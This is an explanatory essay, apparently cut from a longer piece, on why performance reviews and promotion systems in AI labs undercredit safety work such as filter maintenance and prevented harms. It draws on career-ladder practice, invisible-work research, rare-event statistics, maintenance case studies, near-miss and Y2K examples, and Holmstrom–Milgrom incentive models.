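# Performance reviews, promotion and the visibility of safety work in AI labs

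## How do performance reviews work, and what counts as safety work?

A performance review is an employer's periodic judgement of an employee's work. It ends in a rating that affects the employee's pay and chance of promotion. Technology companies usually judge people against a career ladder, a written list of job levels and what each one requires. Much of the argument in a review is about impact, meaning the effect on products, users or the company that reviewers credit to one person. Frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ people to do safety work. This work consists of preventing, detecting or limiting harm from an AI system and keeping the system secure. How well a review can judge safety work depends on who the reviewers are and how much of the work they can see.

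Tech companies commonly run two review cycles a year, each with a self-assessment, a peer review, an assessment by the team's lead and a calibration, according to the blogger lgmoneda's *Continuous Performance Calibration* (2022). *Talent Assessment*, a page in the public staff handbook of the software company GitLab, sets out the company's 2026 cycle date by date. In *Performance & Compensation (for Eng Execs)*, the engineering executive Will Larson describes what companies with several hundred engineers tend to do. Neither of these two fuller accounts concerns a frontier lab, and the labs may differ in the details.

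### One engineer's half-year

Hanna, an invented engineer at an invented lab, maintains a filter that stops a chatbot from helping people write malicious software. On the numbering Larson gives as typical, she is at Level 4, software engineer, and she wants to reach Level 5, senior engineer.

In January she and her manager agree that she will reduce the number of harmless requests the filter blocks by mistake and keep the filter up to date against new tricks. These goals can be quite specific because both of them know the work. The ladder is vaguer, perhaps deliberately. Larson prefers short criteria because people game long ones. At the payments company Stripe, where the promotion criteria included mentorship, he met engineers who booked meetings their colleagues hadn't asked for and counted them as mentoring.

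In June Hanna writes her self-assessment. She alone decides what goes in, and only she knows everything she did that half-year, including the things nobody asked her to do. Her manager may never hear about whatever she leaves out. GitLab encourages this step but doesn't require it, and lets staff use the AI model Claude to gather their accomplishments if a person reviews the result.

Colleagues then write about the parts of her work they came across. Larson finds this feedback very uneven. Some teams take it seriously and produce real insight, while others find honesty too uncomfortable and write nothing useful. Companies disagree about how much to rely on it. The software company Sourcegraph's *Preparing for Calibrations* tells managers to work peer feedback into their reviews before they meet. GitLab's *Promotions and Transfers* says that in a single quarter of 2024, the technology organisation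 stopped requiring peer feedback for promotions and the security division started requiring it. A candidate in the security division needs feedback from at least two colleagues who are already at or above the level the candidate wants.

Next, Hanna's manager proposes a rating. At GitLab the choices are "developing", "performing" and "exceeding", and job responsibilities count for 60% of the rating and company-wide competencies for 40%. The manager has Hanna's self-assessment, the peer comments and six months of working alongside her, and so probably knows more about her work than anyone later in the process.

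The proposed rating goes to a calibration meeting, where managers compare and adjust the ratings they want to give their staff. Hanna does not attend. In Larson's account, five to eight managers from one part of the organisation meet first, including the person they all report to. In the second round, the engineering executive meets with the managers one level below. In the third, the executive checks the results with the personnel team and other executives. Each round takes three to five hours. If six managers each have eight staff, a four-hour meeting allows five minutes per person.

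Larson says the second round has too many names to cover in detail, so it concentrates on promotions, top performers and bottom performers. GitLab asks managers to discuss at least the people at the two extremes of its grid of performance and growth potential. If Hanna's manager has rated her a solid "performing", the managers may not discuss her at all. GitLab expects about a quarter of staff to be "exceeding" and a tenth "developing", but says this is an expectation and not a forced distribution, in which a company fixes the shares in advance.

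Companies set pay after the ratings. The personnel team designs a formula and executives adjust the results, looking mostly at levels, ratings and a budget. A common measure is the compa ratio, a person's salary divided by the benchmark salary for their level. Larson says companies commonly cap it at about 1.1, or 10% above the benchmark. An engineer who has reached that cap gets a raise only if market pay rises or she is promoted, which is one reason promotion matters so much.

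Promotion is a separate decision, even when the same managers make it. GitLab warns that an "exceeding" rating does not guarantee a promotion. Hanna needs a promotion packet, the file of evidence on which the decision is based. GitLab limits the packet to three pages and asks for three results, each with its effect on the business and the candidate's contribution. The packet must also show that she already works at the next level. Some companies give the decision to a committee of senior engineers, who might understand technical work better than general managers would. Larson says the committee's decision often differs from what the candidate's manager has told her, and so feels arbitrary. He mentions stories of Google engineers who spent months on a packet without being promoted.

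### Scarce promotions and distant judges

A good packet may fail for reasons unrelated to the candidate. Larson says that when the pay a review recommends exceeds the budget, the company almost always lowers the recommendation. Senior posts are also limited. GitLab tells managers that a person may be ready for a higher role for which the company has no need, budget or scope, and asks them whether a team has enough senior-level work for another senior engineer. GitLab's *Engineering Career Development* adds that next-level openings are not guaranteed.

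João Alves (2023), in *Making the bug fixes count*, goes further and calls promotion cycles a zero-sum game, because the budget limits the number of promotions. He runs an engineering department and has seen several such processes, though never at the very largest companies. "Zero-sum" is probably a bit strong, since GitLab treats its 15% promotion rate as a guideline, not a cap, and has a procedure for trade-offs when a division overspends. But a manager who argues for Hanna is still often arguing against someone else's candidate. Alves also warns that senior leaders may not want to make room for anything except big releases.

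Most of the people who must be persuaded in a calibration meeting do not know the employee's work. SHRM, an association of personnel managers, quotes Michelle Biro of the appliance maker Whirlpool as saying that whoever represents an employee there must be able to explain what the employee accomplished and answer challenges from the group. Larson has met managers who present their team's work terribly and others who talk until the opposition gives up. He thinks outcomes depend a good deal on how comfortable each manager is in these meetings.

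According to critter.blog's *What goes down at performance review calibration?* (2022), saying that an employee did something is far less persuasive than saying that it improved some measure by a given percentage. GitLab wants the results in its promotion documents to make sense to people in other functions, because a consistent format leaves less room for bias. Hanna cut mistaken blocks by, say, 40%, a result anyone can understand. But she also spent perhaps half her time updating the filter to keep up with attackers' new tricks, and it is about as good in June as it was in January. A manager from the billing team would need to know what the attackers had been doing to see why that was hard.

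### Five kinds of safety work

Hanna's job is only one kind of safety work. A frontier lab's safety work divides roughly into research, testing before release, building and maintaining safeguards and monitoring, incident response, and advising the lab to delay or refuse something. One person may do several of these in a week, but they look very different after six months.

Research on how models go wrong, and on how to train or control them better, does well in performance reviews because it can produce a finished paper for the reviewer to look at. Other teams may also have adopted the method, and outside researchers may have praised it, which helps a manager who cannot assess the mathematics. Six months spent on an idea that failed leaves less to show, as in any research job.

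Before a model is released, testers check what dangerous things it can do and how easily people can misuse it. When they find a serious fault, the performance reviewer gets a dated report and usually a fix. When they find nothing, the report is just as long, but it is equally consistent with a safe model and a weak test, and only someone who understands the test can say which is more likely.

Reviewers can see work on a safeguard more easily when the safeguard is new. Releasing a new filter counts as a launch, just as releasing a new product, feature or model does, and it comes with a date, an owner and before-and-after figures. The engineer who takes over the filter has a list of small updates, some nights on call and a metric that stays flat. In monitoring, too, reviewers can see that someone built an alarm system, but have much more trouble seeing that someone keeps it up to date.

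Incident response may be the most visible safety work while an incident lasts. Executives follow it hour by hour, and afterwards a timeline lists the people involved. But whether a responder has such a timeline to show depends on luck. In a half-year without incidents, the responder has drills and written procedures to show instead. If there was a serious incident, somebody may ask why the responder's own team let the problem through.

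When someone recommends holding a model back or not building something, the reviewer has little evidence of that work beyond a memo and perhaps the memory of a tense meeting. If the lab took the advice, the reviewer can easily estimate the cost of the delayed or cancelled product, but can't be sure that the advice prevented any harm.

So an ordinary review does not disadvantage all safety staff equally. A researcher with a well-received paper could easily do better than a product engineer whose feature flopped, while people who maintain systems or advise delay have the most trouble. This follows from how reviews work in general and is not a finding about any particular lab. Evidence that a lab promotes many safety researchers therefore does not rule out that it neglects the people who keep its filters running.

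### Invisible work and glue work

In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999), the sociologists Star and Strauss start from the claim that "No work is inherently either visible or invisible." People always see work through indicators, such as straining muscles, a finished object or a changed state of affairs. Which indicators count depends on the setting and is open to negotiation. On this view, whether maintaining a filter is visible depends on what reviewers look for. If they look for finished objects and changed states of affairs, they will miss it, because the maintainer's achievement is keeping the state of affairs the same.

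The paper appeared in a special issue of a journal on computer-supported work. The issue's introduction, *A Web on the Wind* (Nardi and Engeström, 1998), summarises three ways in which Star and Strauss think work becomes invisible. Others may treat the worker as a non-person, as with domestic servants. The work may fade into the background, as much of nursing does. Or managers may replace both the worker and the work with a set of formal or quantitative indicators. The third is closest to a calibration meeting, where a rating and two or three bullet points stand in for Hanna. Talking About Organizations, a podcast on organisational research, instead groups Star and Strauss's cases by whether the worker, the product or both are invisible. The adviser who argues for delay is a visible worker with an invisible product, because everyone in the meeting knows who spoke but nobody can point to what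 the advice achieved.

Nardi and Engeström also give a case where invisibility did damage. Apple closed its highly regarded industrial library during budget cuts. In September 1997 the library's defenders showed a senior executive around in a last attempt to save it, and he remarked, "The engineers should already know all this, shouldn't they?" In their introduction, Nardi and Engeström blame the closure only partly on the invisibility of the librarians' work, which seems fair, since a company short of money might have closed a library it fully understood.

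Programmers know this work as "glue work", a term from a talk by the software engineer Tanya Reilly. Reilly (2020), in *Optimizing the 'glue work' in your team*, describes it as the less glamorous and often "less-promotable" work that a team needs to succeed. The talk predates that 2020 listing, since Robinson (2018), in *being sticky*, recommended the slides in November 2018.

Reilly tells a story, combined from many true ones, about an engineer who helps her colleagues work better. The engineer writes guides for new staff, notices that two teams are building incompatible things, gets the whole organisation to agree on testing standards, and clears up a confusion that had kept a star programmer stuck for weeks. Everyone thanks her, and her performance reviews are excellent. But when she is considered for promotion, the company tells her that she has not had enough impact and might consider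 becoming a project manager.

Her colleagues saw and praised her work, but the promotion process did not count it. In the librarians' case, the executive apparently never noticed the work at all. The term "invisible work" has to cover necessary work that the people judging performance don't see, as well as necessary work they see but don't count. A better promotion packet might help when the work goes unseen, but it would do little for an engineer whose company has already decided that her sort of work is not what the next level requires.

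Whether safety work counts as glue work depends on the person's role. Reilly points out that the same task can be a distraction for one person and the core of the job for another; an engineer gets no credit for organising a team outing, but an events coordinator does. Hanna's filter is her job, but a product engineer who spends three weeks chasing a safety flaw in somebody else's feature is doing glue work, and the career ladder may not list it. Reilly advises people in that position to keep evidence of what they made happen and, if that fails, to stop doing glue work until they are promoted. She says explicitly that this means not catching things that are about to drop. This is sound career advice, but it is alarming if one of those things is a safety check.

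Sean Goedecke argues in *Glue work considered harmful* that companies deliberately leave glue work unrewarded because they do not want engineers to prioritize it. They want engineers to ship features, and they can accept teams that run at 60% efficiency. In his view, an engineer who does glue work everywhere is putting her own judgement of what the company needs ahead of its leaders'. He thinks she should do it for the projects she is responsible for, and be rewarded when those succeed.

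His argument is a weak defence of neglecting safety, because it depends on inefficiency being tolerable, and a serious accident is not a form of inefficiency. It is more plausible as an explanation of the neglect. If a lab's reviews give little credit for safety work, the reviewers may be unable to see the work, or the leadership may want less of it than the safety staff do. Better evidence in the packet would help only in the first case.

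In *performance review incentives*, the programmer Kent Beck describes the review as an incentive system designed to change employees' behaviour and align their incentives with those of investors. If he is right, employees will tend to do less of the work that reviews overlook. Applied to frontier labs, this reasoning leads to the disputed claim that reviews reward launches over prevented harms and that this weakens safety. The two parts of the claim need separate evidence, because reviews could favour launches while safety staff, who may care about the work for its own sake, keep doing it.

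## Why is a prevented harm so hard to credit?

Hanna's reviewers would judge her filter more fairly if they knew what the attackers had been doing. That knowledge would help much less with the rarest and worst failures. Even Hanna, who knows the filter best, cannot tell from a quiet half-year whether she prevented a disaster or none was coming.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year, and a safeguard halves that to 1%. If a failure would cost the lab $500 million, the safeguard saves $5 million a year on average, far more than the salary of the engineer who maintains it. These figures are made up, and real ones would be much less certain. But in any given year, there will most likely be no serious failure, with or without the safeguard.

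| Period | Chance of no failure without the safeguard | Chance of no failure with it |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| One year | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Ten years | 81.7% | 90.4% |

The ten-year figures are 0.98 and 0.99, each raised to the tenth power. A lab that never built the safeguard would still have about a four-in-five chance of going ten years without an incident.

To tell the two cases apart, an analyst would have to count failures over many system-years, a system-year being one system running for one year. Say she knows the old failure rate exactly. She accepts a 5% risk of crediting a useless safeguard and wants an 80% chance of recognising one that works. The standard approximation for the number of system-years she needs, n, is:

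n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.01 × 0.99)) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)]² ≈ 986

The two square roots measure how much the result of a single system-year varies by chance, first without the safeguard and then with it. The multipliers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The answer is so large because the formula divides by a difference of only one percentage point and then squares the result.

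A rough check gives a similar result. In 1,000 system-years, the analyst should expect about 20 failures without the safeguard and 10 with it. If she credits the safeguard whenever she counts 12 or fewer, she will wrongly credit one that has no effect about 4% of the time and recognise one that works about 79% of the time.

A six-month review of one system covers half a system-year. The lab would need about 2,000 such reviews, or ten years of records from 100 similar systems. That estimate assumes the old failure rate is known exactly, and nobody at a frontier lab knows it that well. If the analyst had to compare systems with and without the safeguard, she would need about 1,800 system-years of each.

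A clean record should barely change a reviewer's opinion, even if she only needs to form a reasonable view and isn't running a significance test. If she starts out thinking it 50% likely that the safeguard works as described and 50% likely that it does nothing, a clean half-year should raise her to 50.1%, and ten clean years to 52.5%. A single failure should drop her to 33%. So one piece of bad luck would hurt Hanna much more than a good record would help her.

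All of this applies only when the failure is rare. If attackers got past the old filter 200 times a month and get past the new one 100 times, one month of data is enough to show that the new filter works better. Much everyday safety work has results that are this easy to measure, and a reviewer who can't see them probably hasn't looked.

### Why neglect looks like hard work

Repenning and Sterman took the title of *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (2001) from a complaint by an engineer at a car company. Over a decade, they did more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil, and built a model of why companies neglect maintenance and improvement when everyone agrees that both are worthwhile.

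In the model, output depends on how many hours people work and on the capability of the process, meaning how much each hour produces. Working 20% longer each week might raise output by 20%, but only while the overtime lasts, whereas a better process raises the output of every later hour. Capability grows slowly as people improve the process, and declines as machines wear out and procedures go out of date. Improving a simple machine process takes a few months to pay off, while improving something as complicated as product development can take several years.

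When output falls short of the target, managers can press people to work harder or to work smarter. Working harder gets results at once, while working smarter takes longer and sometimes fails because a team may not find the real cause of a defect. So managers press for more work, and people give up their breaks and then their evenings. When they have no spare time left, they start skipping maintenance, training and documentation.

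Output then rises again, because a machine that misses its service does not break down right away. Repenning and Sterman describe a "grace period" in which supervisors get extra production and save on maintenance. Later the machines start failing, output drops below target, and managers demand still more work, which leaves even less time for maintenance. This cycle is called the capability trap. In the model's simulations, working harder improves performance at first and later worsens it, while working smarter does the opposite.

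The grace period could be very long for a safeguard against a rare failure. In the made-up example, a lab that dropped the safeguard would go fifty years on average before a serious failure, and would save the engineer's salary every year until then.

Repenning and Sterman also explain why managers don't learn from this. People tend to look for causes close to their effects, and a worker standing beside a defective part is closer than a maintenance schedule that somebody cut last year. Suppose a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each person and decides that the staff are slacking. Under pressure, each person finds two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and takes the other four from training and process improvement without the manager noticing. He sees the six extra hours and concludes that each person had been wasting all six, when the true figure was two. When the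 neglected process fails months later, he blames the staff again.

Staff help keep their manager unaware of problems. At one firm, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each of them hid known defects, hoping someone else's would come out first.

Promotion then deepens the trap. A company that depends on last-minute rescues rewards the people who perform them, and over time these people fill its senior ranks and favour others like themselves. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman that he or she had got ahead by delivering programmes under duress. If the same thing happens in a lab, some of the managers in Hanna's calibration meeting owe their careers to rescues. The evidence that promotion works this way is a handful of interviews, though. Repenning and Sterman offer no promotion records to show how often rescuers are promoted ahead of maintainers.

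### Du Pont and the Lima refinery

When chemical plants have to cut costs, they still have to repair whatever breaks, so managers cut planned maintenance. More equipment then breaks, and the repairs take up the mechanics' time, leaving less for planned maintenance. There are figures from two companies that escaped this cycle. One of them, Du Pont, found in 1991 that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant than the industry's leaders, but its plants ran 10–15% less.

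A team led by Du Pont manager Winston Ledet turned a model of this process into a role-playing game. Players who put planned maintenance first saw costs rise and running time fall before both improved, all within a few hours instead of months. Some 1,200 people had taken part by the end of 1992. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% in plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% in 23 comparable plants that did not. Company-wide job cuts then limited how far the programme could spread.

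BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, introduced the game in 1994. Its maintenance costs rose by 30% during the first six months, so a half-yearly review would have judged the programme at its worst. The refinery's managers had seen costs rise like this in the game and kept going. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998, and safety incidents and lost hours fell to a quarter of their earlier level. Members of one team had known for eight years how to stop the refinery from burning off butane. When the team finally did it, the work took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year.

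These were not controlled experiments. The Du Pont plants that took up the programme may already have had better managers, and the Lima staff were also trying to save their jobs, since BP announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery. Lima also had twelve pump failures a week, so its staff could count the ones they prevented, which a lab worried about a catastrophe cannot do.

If neglect feeds on itself like this, we would expect far more companies to fail than do. A later paper, *Making the Numbers?*, calls this "the Puzzle of Only Occasional Disaster" in its subtitle. The 2001 model suggests one answer, which is that the effect of a shortcut depends on the condition of the plant. A plant in good condition can put off some maintenance to meet a quarterly target and catch up afterwards. In a plant where machines are already breaking down, nobody has time to catch up, so the same delay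 starts the cycle of neglect. Most managers who take a shortcut would then see no harm from it, and might reasonably, though wrongly, conclude that the work they skipped was unnecessary.

### Near misses

Near misses ought to make prevented harms easier to credit, because they are much more common than disasters and nobody has to wait 1,000 system-years for evidence. But a near miss looks a lot like a success, since nothing terrible happens in either case.

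The business-school researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants, including students, NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the successful one, and both significantly better than the manager whose mission failed. Dillon and Tinsley argue that a near miss lowers the risk people feel without changing the statistical risk, and so encourages them to take bigger risks next time.

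A reviewer who makes the same mistake would give equal credit to a product lead who ran a safety test and one who skipped it without causing harm. The lead who ran the test might even get a worse review for launching two weeks later.

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart in 2003 after a piece of foam struck it at launch. Foam had struck on at least seven earlier launches, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). The article also reports that Peter Madsen, a business professor, studied two decades of anomalies on unmanned NASA flights and found that NASA was less likely to report near misses when its leaders put less emphasis on safety. A drop in reported near misses could therefore mean that a team has become less careful, and a reviewer who knows only the number could easily reward the team for it.

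People can learn to read near misses differently. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened. In *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014), business students and NASA staff judged near misses more critically after seeing messages about accountability. These results are encouraging, but it is harder to think about luck in a calibration meeting with five minutes per person than when filling out a questionnaire.

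### Voters, floods and relief cheques

Elections show how a much larger sample of people judge prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared how almost every US county voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending there on disaster relief and on preparedness, such as flood control. The analysis controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

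Voters rewarded spending on relief. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

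Yet preparedness seems to have saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimate that spending 1% more on it over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in a single cycle. They put the total saving at about $15 per dollar, after allowing for interest and the gradual decay of things like flood defences.

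The $15 figure is an average over the projects the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project on the list would probably save less. The estimate is also imprecise. Based on the standard error they report, the saving in one cycle could plausibly be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar.

Healy and Malhotra's study of voters is weaker evidence about performance reviews than it first appears. Voters did not reward disaster preparedness, and the study's possible explanations include that they could not see the floods it prevented and that the benefits took a long time to arrive. But preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term won no votes either, which counts against the long wait. Voters also rewarded relief only when it was paid directly to individuals, and gave no credit for collective relief such as clearing debris,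 which anyone could see. They may simply have liked receiving money, whereas a manager in a calibration meeting receives no money from either the product team or the safety team.

Later research also disputes the idea that voters care so little about preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who found that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. If they are right, politicians miss out on some credit because they never ask for it.

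### False claims and the year-2000 repairs

A voter who doubts that a flood project works has a decent reason not to reward it, and a reviewer can have the same doubt about a safeguard. In the example above, a half-year with a useless safeguard would still pass without incident 99 times out of 100. If reviewers took every such half-year as proof of a prevented harm, the engineer with the useless safeguard would get credit almost as often as the engineer with the good one.

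Claims of prevented harm are also easy to inflate. A safeguard's value depends on how likely the failure was, how much the safeguard reduced that likelihood and how much harm the failure would have done. The person seeking promotion often supplies all three estimates. An engineer who halved a yearly risk of 2% can make her contribution look five times as large by saying the risk was 10%. A year without a failure wouldn't expose the exaggeration, because most years would pass without one even at 10%.

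The year 2000 bug is the biggest case of this kind, and people still argue about it. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent years finding and repairing these programs, at a worldwide cost commonly estimated in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many of the programmers who had done the work took this as proof of its value, while sceptics concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, not least by consultants who sold the repairs.

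Italy and Russia started late and spent comparatively little, and many small businesses did almost nothing, yet they too had few serious problems. This gave the sceptics a good argument. Defenders of the repairs replied that some of these places depended less on computers, that others were running software its makers had already fixed, and that late starters could learn from everyone else which faults mattered. The comparison could not settle the question, because nobody had chosen at random which countries would repair their computers.

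Some faults did remain and cause harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results. The error went on for months in 2000 before staff traced it. People who say that nothing happened can easily overlook such an inconspicuous failure.

Both sides could be partly right, since some repairs surely prevented expensive failures and some of the money was surely wasted. But a manager could not use a verdict on the whole effort to decide which programmer deserved a bonus. The best evidence for that decision came from tests run before the date. Testers could set a computer's clock forward to 2000, watch the payroll program fail, repair it and run it again. A programmer with that record had shown that the fault was real and that the repair worked, which no one could infer from a quiet January.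 Safety staff at a lab can do something similar by attacking their own filter before and after a change. But they are in a worse position with a rare catastrophe than the programmers of 1999, who knew exactly when the failure would come and roughly what it would look like.

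## What happens when only some of the work can be measured?

Most engineers do some work that reviewers can measure and some that they can't. An employer that rewards only the measurable work gives its staff a reason to spend less time on the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a mathematical model of this problem. One of its examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while opponents, who preferred a fixed salary, thought teachers would drill basic skills at the expense of curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover.

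### The bonus for a single task

In the model, the employer can't see how hard an employee works, only a measure of her output that equals her effort plus random noise. He pays her a fixed salary plus a bonus proportional to that measure. She dislikes uncertain pay, while he doesn't mind risk. Each extra unit of effort is harder for her than the one before, and she chooses her level of effort once, without adjusting it as results come in. Holmstrom and Milgrom think the model best suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, so a half-yearly review covers about the right length of time.

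If she has only one task and each unit of effort is worth 1 to the employer, the best bonus rate is:

α = 1 ÷ (1 + r c σ²)

Here α is the share of each unit of measured output that she receives, r is how strongly she dislikes risk, c is how steeply the cost of effort rises as she does more, and σ² is the variance of the noise, meaning how much luck affects the measure.

To derive the formula, suppose that effort t is as bad for her as losing ct²/2 in pay. She works until the burden of one more unit equals the bonus it earns, which happens at t = α/c. Together, she and the employer then gain α/c in output, but lose α²/2c to the burden of her effort and rα²σ²/2 to the burden of uncertain pay. The formula gives the α that maximizes the gain minus the losses.

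With a perfect measure, σ² is zero and she should receive the full value of what she adds. If r c σ² equals 1, she should receive half of that value, and if it equals 9, a tenth. A half-yearly count of prevented catastrophes would be almost pure noise, so the best bonus for it would be close to zero. An employer who applied the formula to each task separately would pay well for launches and almost nothing for preventing catastrophes, which would be a mistake if the two tasks compete for the same person's time.

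### When launches and safety compete

Suppose the employer can measure only launches, and the employee would do some safety work without a bonus. In simplified notation, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best launch bonus becomes:

α = (L − kS) ÷ (1 + r c′ σ²)

L is the value of another launch hour, S is the value of another safety hour, and k is how much safety time each extra launch hour displaces. The symbol c′ replaces c because the burden of each extra launch hour rises more slowly when she can cut safety work to make room for it.

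Suppose L is 1 and S is 3. If each extra launch hour displaces a quarter of an hour of safety work, the top of the fraction falls from 1 to 0.25. If it displaces a third of an hour, the best launch bonus is zero, however accurately the employer can count launches. If the tasks help each other, as they might when an engineer who has just built a feature finds it easier to check, k is negative and the launch bonus should be larger.

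In the extreme case, a worker cares about his total effort but not how he divides it between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a home. The customer can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. The best contract then pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. He is willing to do a certain amount of work anyway, and will divide it as the customer wishes. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, would give him a reason to put all his effort into finishing on time.

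### Hanna's forty hours

Suppose the lab moves Hanna to a product team, where she divides a 40-hour week between building features for launch and checking them for safety flaws. The lab values each hour of building at 1, each of the first 16 hours of checking at 3 and any further hours of checking at 0. Her reviewers can count launches but can't judge her safety checks.

| Arrangement | Launch hours | Safety hours | Value to the lab |
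|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay, agreed split | 24 | 16 | 72 |
| Launch bonus, no checks | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Launch bonus, no checks, break-even | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| Launch bonus, all checks kept | 28 | 16 | 76 |

On flat pay, Hanna has no reason to prefer either task and keeps to the split she agreed with her manager. If a launch bonus leads her to spend all 40 hours on launches, the lab loses 44% of the value of her week and also has to pay the bonus. She would have to work 72 hours a week on launches to make up the loss. Even if flat pay led her to do only her 16 hours of checks, her week would be worth 48, compared with 40 if she spent all her hours on launches.

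The last row of the table drops the assumption that Hanna doesn't care which task she does. If she cares about safety for its own sake, she may keep all 16 hours of checks and work four extra hours on launches to earn some of the bonus. The value of her week then rises to 76, so the bonus could be worth paying if it costs less than 4.

Her concern for safety has to outweigh the bonus, though. If she would give up $30 to do another hour of checks, a bonus of $20 per launch hour won't change her mind, but one of $50 will. The sixteenth hour of checks probably feels less urgent to her than the first, so a moderate bonus might make her skip a few hours, which her manager could easily miss. Each hour of checks she drops loses the lab as much value as three extra hours of launch work would add. A lab that hires people because they worry about AI may well be closer to 76 than to 40, but we can't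 determine that from the model.

Another solution is to split the job. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, one employee should take the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong bonuses, while the other takes the rest, with weaker bonuses and a somewhat lighter workload. Hanna could then earn flat pay for checking everyone's features while her colleagues earned launch bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that they exaggerate how freely an employer can divide tasks. For example, a colleague who writes careless code to launch sooner makes more work for Hanna, and the lab can't make her responsible for all the care his code needs.

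Some employers seem to behave as the model predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food franchisees paid at most 10% of their sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has reason to protect it, whereas a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it. This pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since the two kinds of restaurant may attract different people.

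Frontier AI is not a stable industry, and Holmström said in his 2016 Nobel lecture that pay for performance suits stable industries and jobs where success is easy to quantify (Baskin, *In Nobel Prize lecture, lessons for managing employee incentives*).

### Promotion as a contest

A lab could take this advice and pay no launch bonuses, but still reward launches heavily through promotion. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a promotion would raise Hanna's pay by $60,000 a year for five years, or $300,000 in total. If moving ten hours a week from checks to launches for half a year raised her chance of promotion by five percentage points, the move would be worth $15,000 to her, or about $58 for each of the 260 hours.

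Unlike an hourly bonus, promotion also comes rarely and all at once. One more launch does little for an engineer who has just been promoted, but it may help her a great deal if her case comes up next month, so she has the most reason to skip a check just before the decision.

When posts are limited, Hanna also has to beat her colleagues. Suppose she and an equally good engineer are competing for one post. Each has an even chance whether both keep their 16 hours of checks or both drop them, but their weeks are worth 144 to the lab with the checks and only 80 without. Once both have dropped the checks, an engineer who resumed them alone would risk losing the post, because the other would have more launches to show. Competition is weaker where a company promotes everyone who meets the standard. Strong competition can also give people a reason to withhold help from colleagues or even sabotage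 them.

Companies still have a good reason to compare engineers with one another, because doing so cancels out some of the bad luck they share, such as a slow market that hurts every product. But the comparison doesn't make Hanna's checks any easier to see.

Other employers can also influence which work people prefer. *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*, from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, gives the example of a surgeon who may spend a hospital's money on work that helps her career elsewhere. Outside employers can see a successful launch or a published safety paper, but probably not a confidential check that delayed a launch. Even if Hanna's lab gave her full credit for her checks, she might prefer launches because they would help her get her next job.

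### Roads, sewers and Chinese city leaders

The best field evidence on promotion and the choice between more and less visible work comes from Chinese cities. Wu, Deng and colleagues (*Incentives and Outcomes*, 2013) studied the Communist Party secretaries and mayors of 283 cities from 2000 to 2009. They estimated how an official's chance of promotion in a given year varied with the city's economic growth and with its spending on transport (roads, bridges and public transport) and the environment (sewers, waste treatment and green space). The estimates controlled for each official's age, education and earlier posts, and for lasting differences between cities.

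Environmental spending seems to have improved air quality in Chinese cities. In a February 2013 draft, Wu and colleagues found that a city that spent one standard deviation more on the environment, about 0.4% of the local economy, increased its share of days with top-grade air by about one percentage point more that year. The average increase was only 0.86 points a year. China's leaders kept calling for environmental protection, but the environment's share of urban infrastructure spending nationally fell from 25.4% in 2000 to 21.3% in 2009.

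The table gives the changes in promotion chances from the July 2013 draft and the average yearly chances from the February one.

| | Party secretaries | Mayors |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly chance of promotion | 11% | 20% |
| One standard deviation more growth than under the predecessor | +4.8 points | +9.9 points |
| One standard deviation more environmental spending | −8.2 points | −6.0 points |
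| More transport spending, at the same growth | no detectable effect | no detectable effect |

Wu and colleagues suggest that officials favoured transport because it raised growth, and growth got them promoted. But the effect of transport on growth looks weak. By their estimate, one standard deviation more transport investment added only 0.16 percentage points to growth the next year. Even if a mayor kept that up for a whole term, it would raise the yearly chance of promotion by only about half a percentage point. The promotion penalty for environmental spending is much larger, and growth explains little of it, because environmental spending had no detectable effect on growth.

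The results also suggest that officials competed mainly against their predecessors' records rather than against their colleagues. Of three measures of growth, only growth compared with the predecessor's term was associated with a better chance of promotion. Growing faster than other cities in the same province made no detectable difference.

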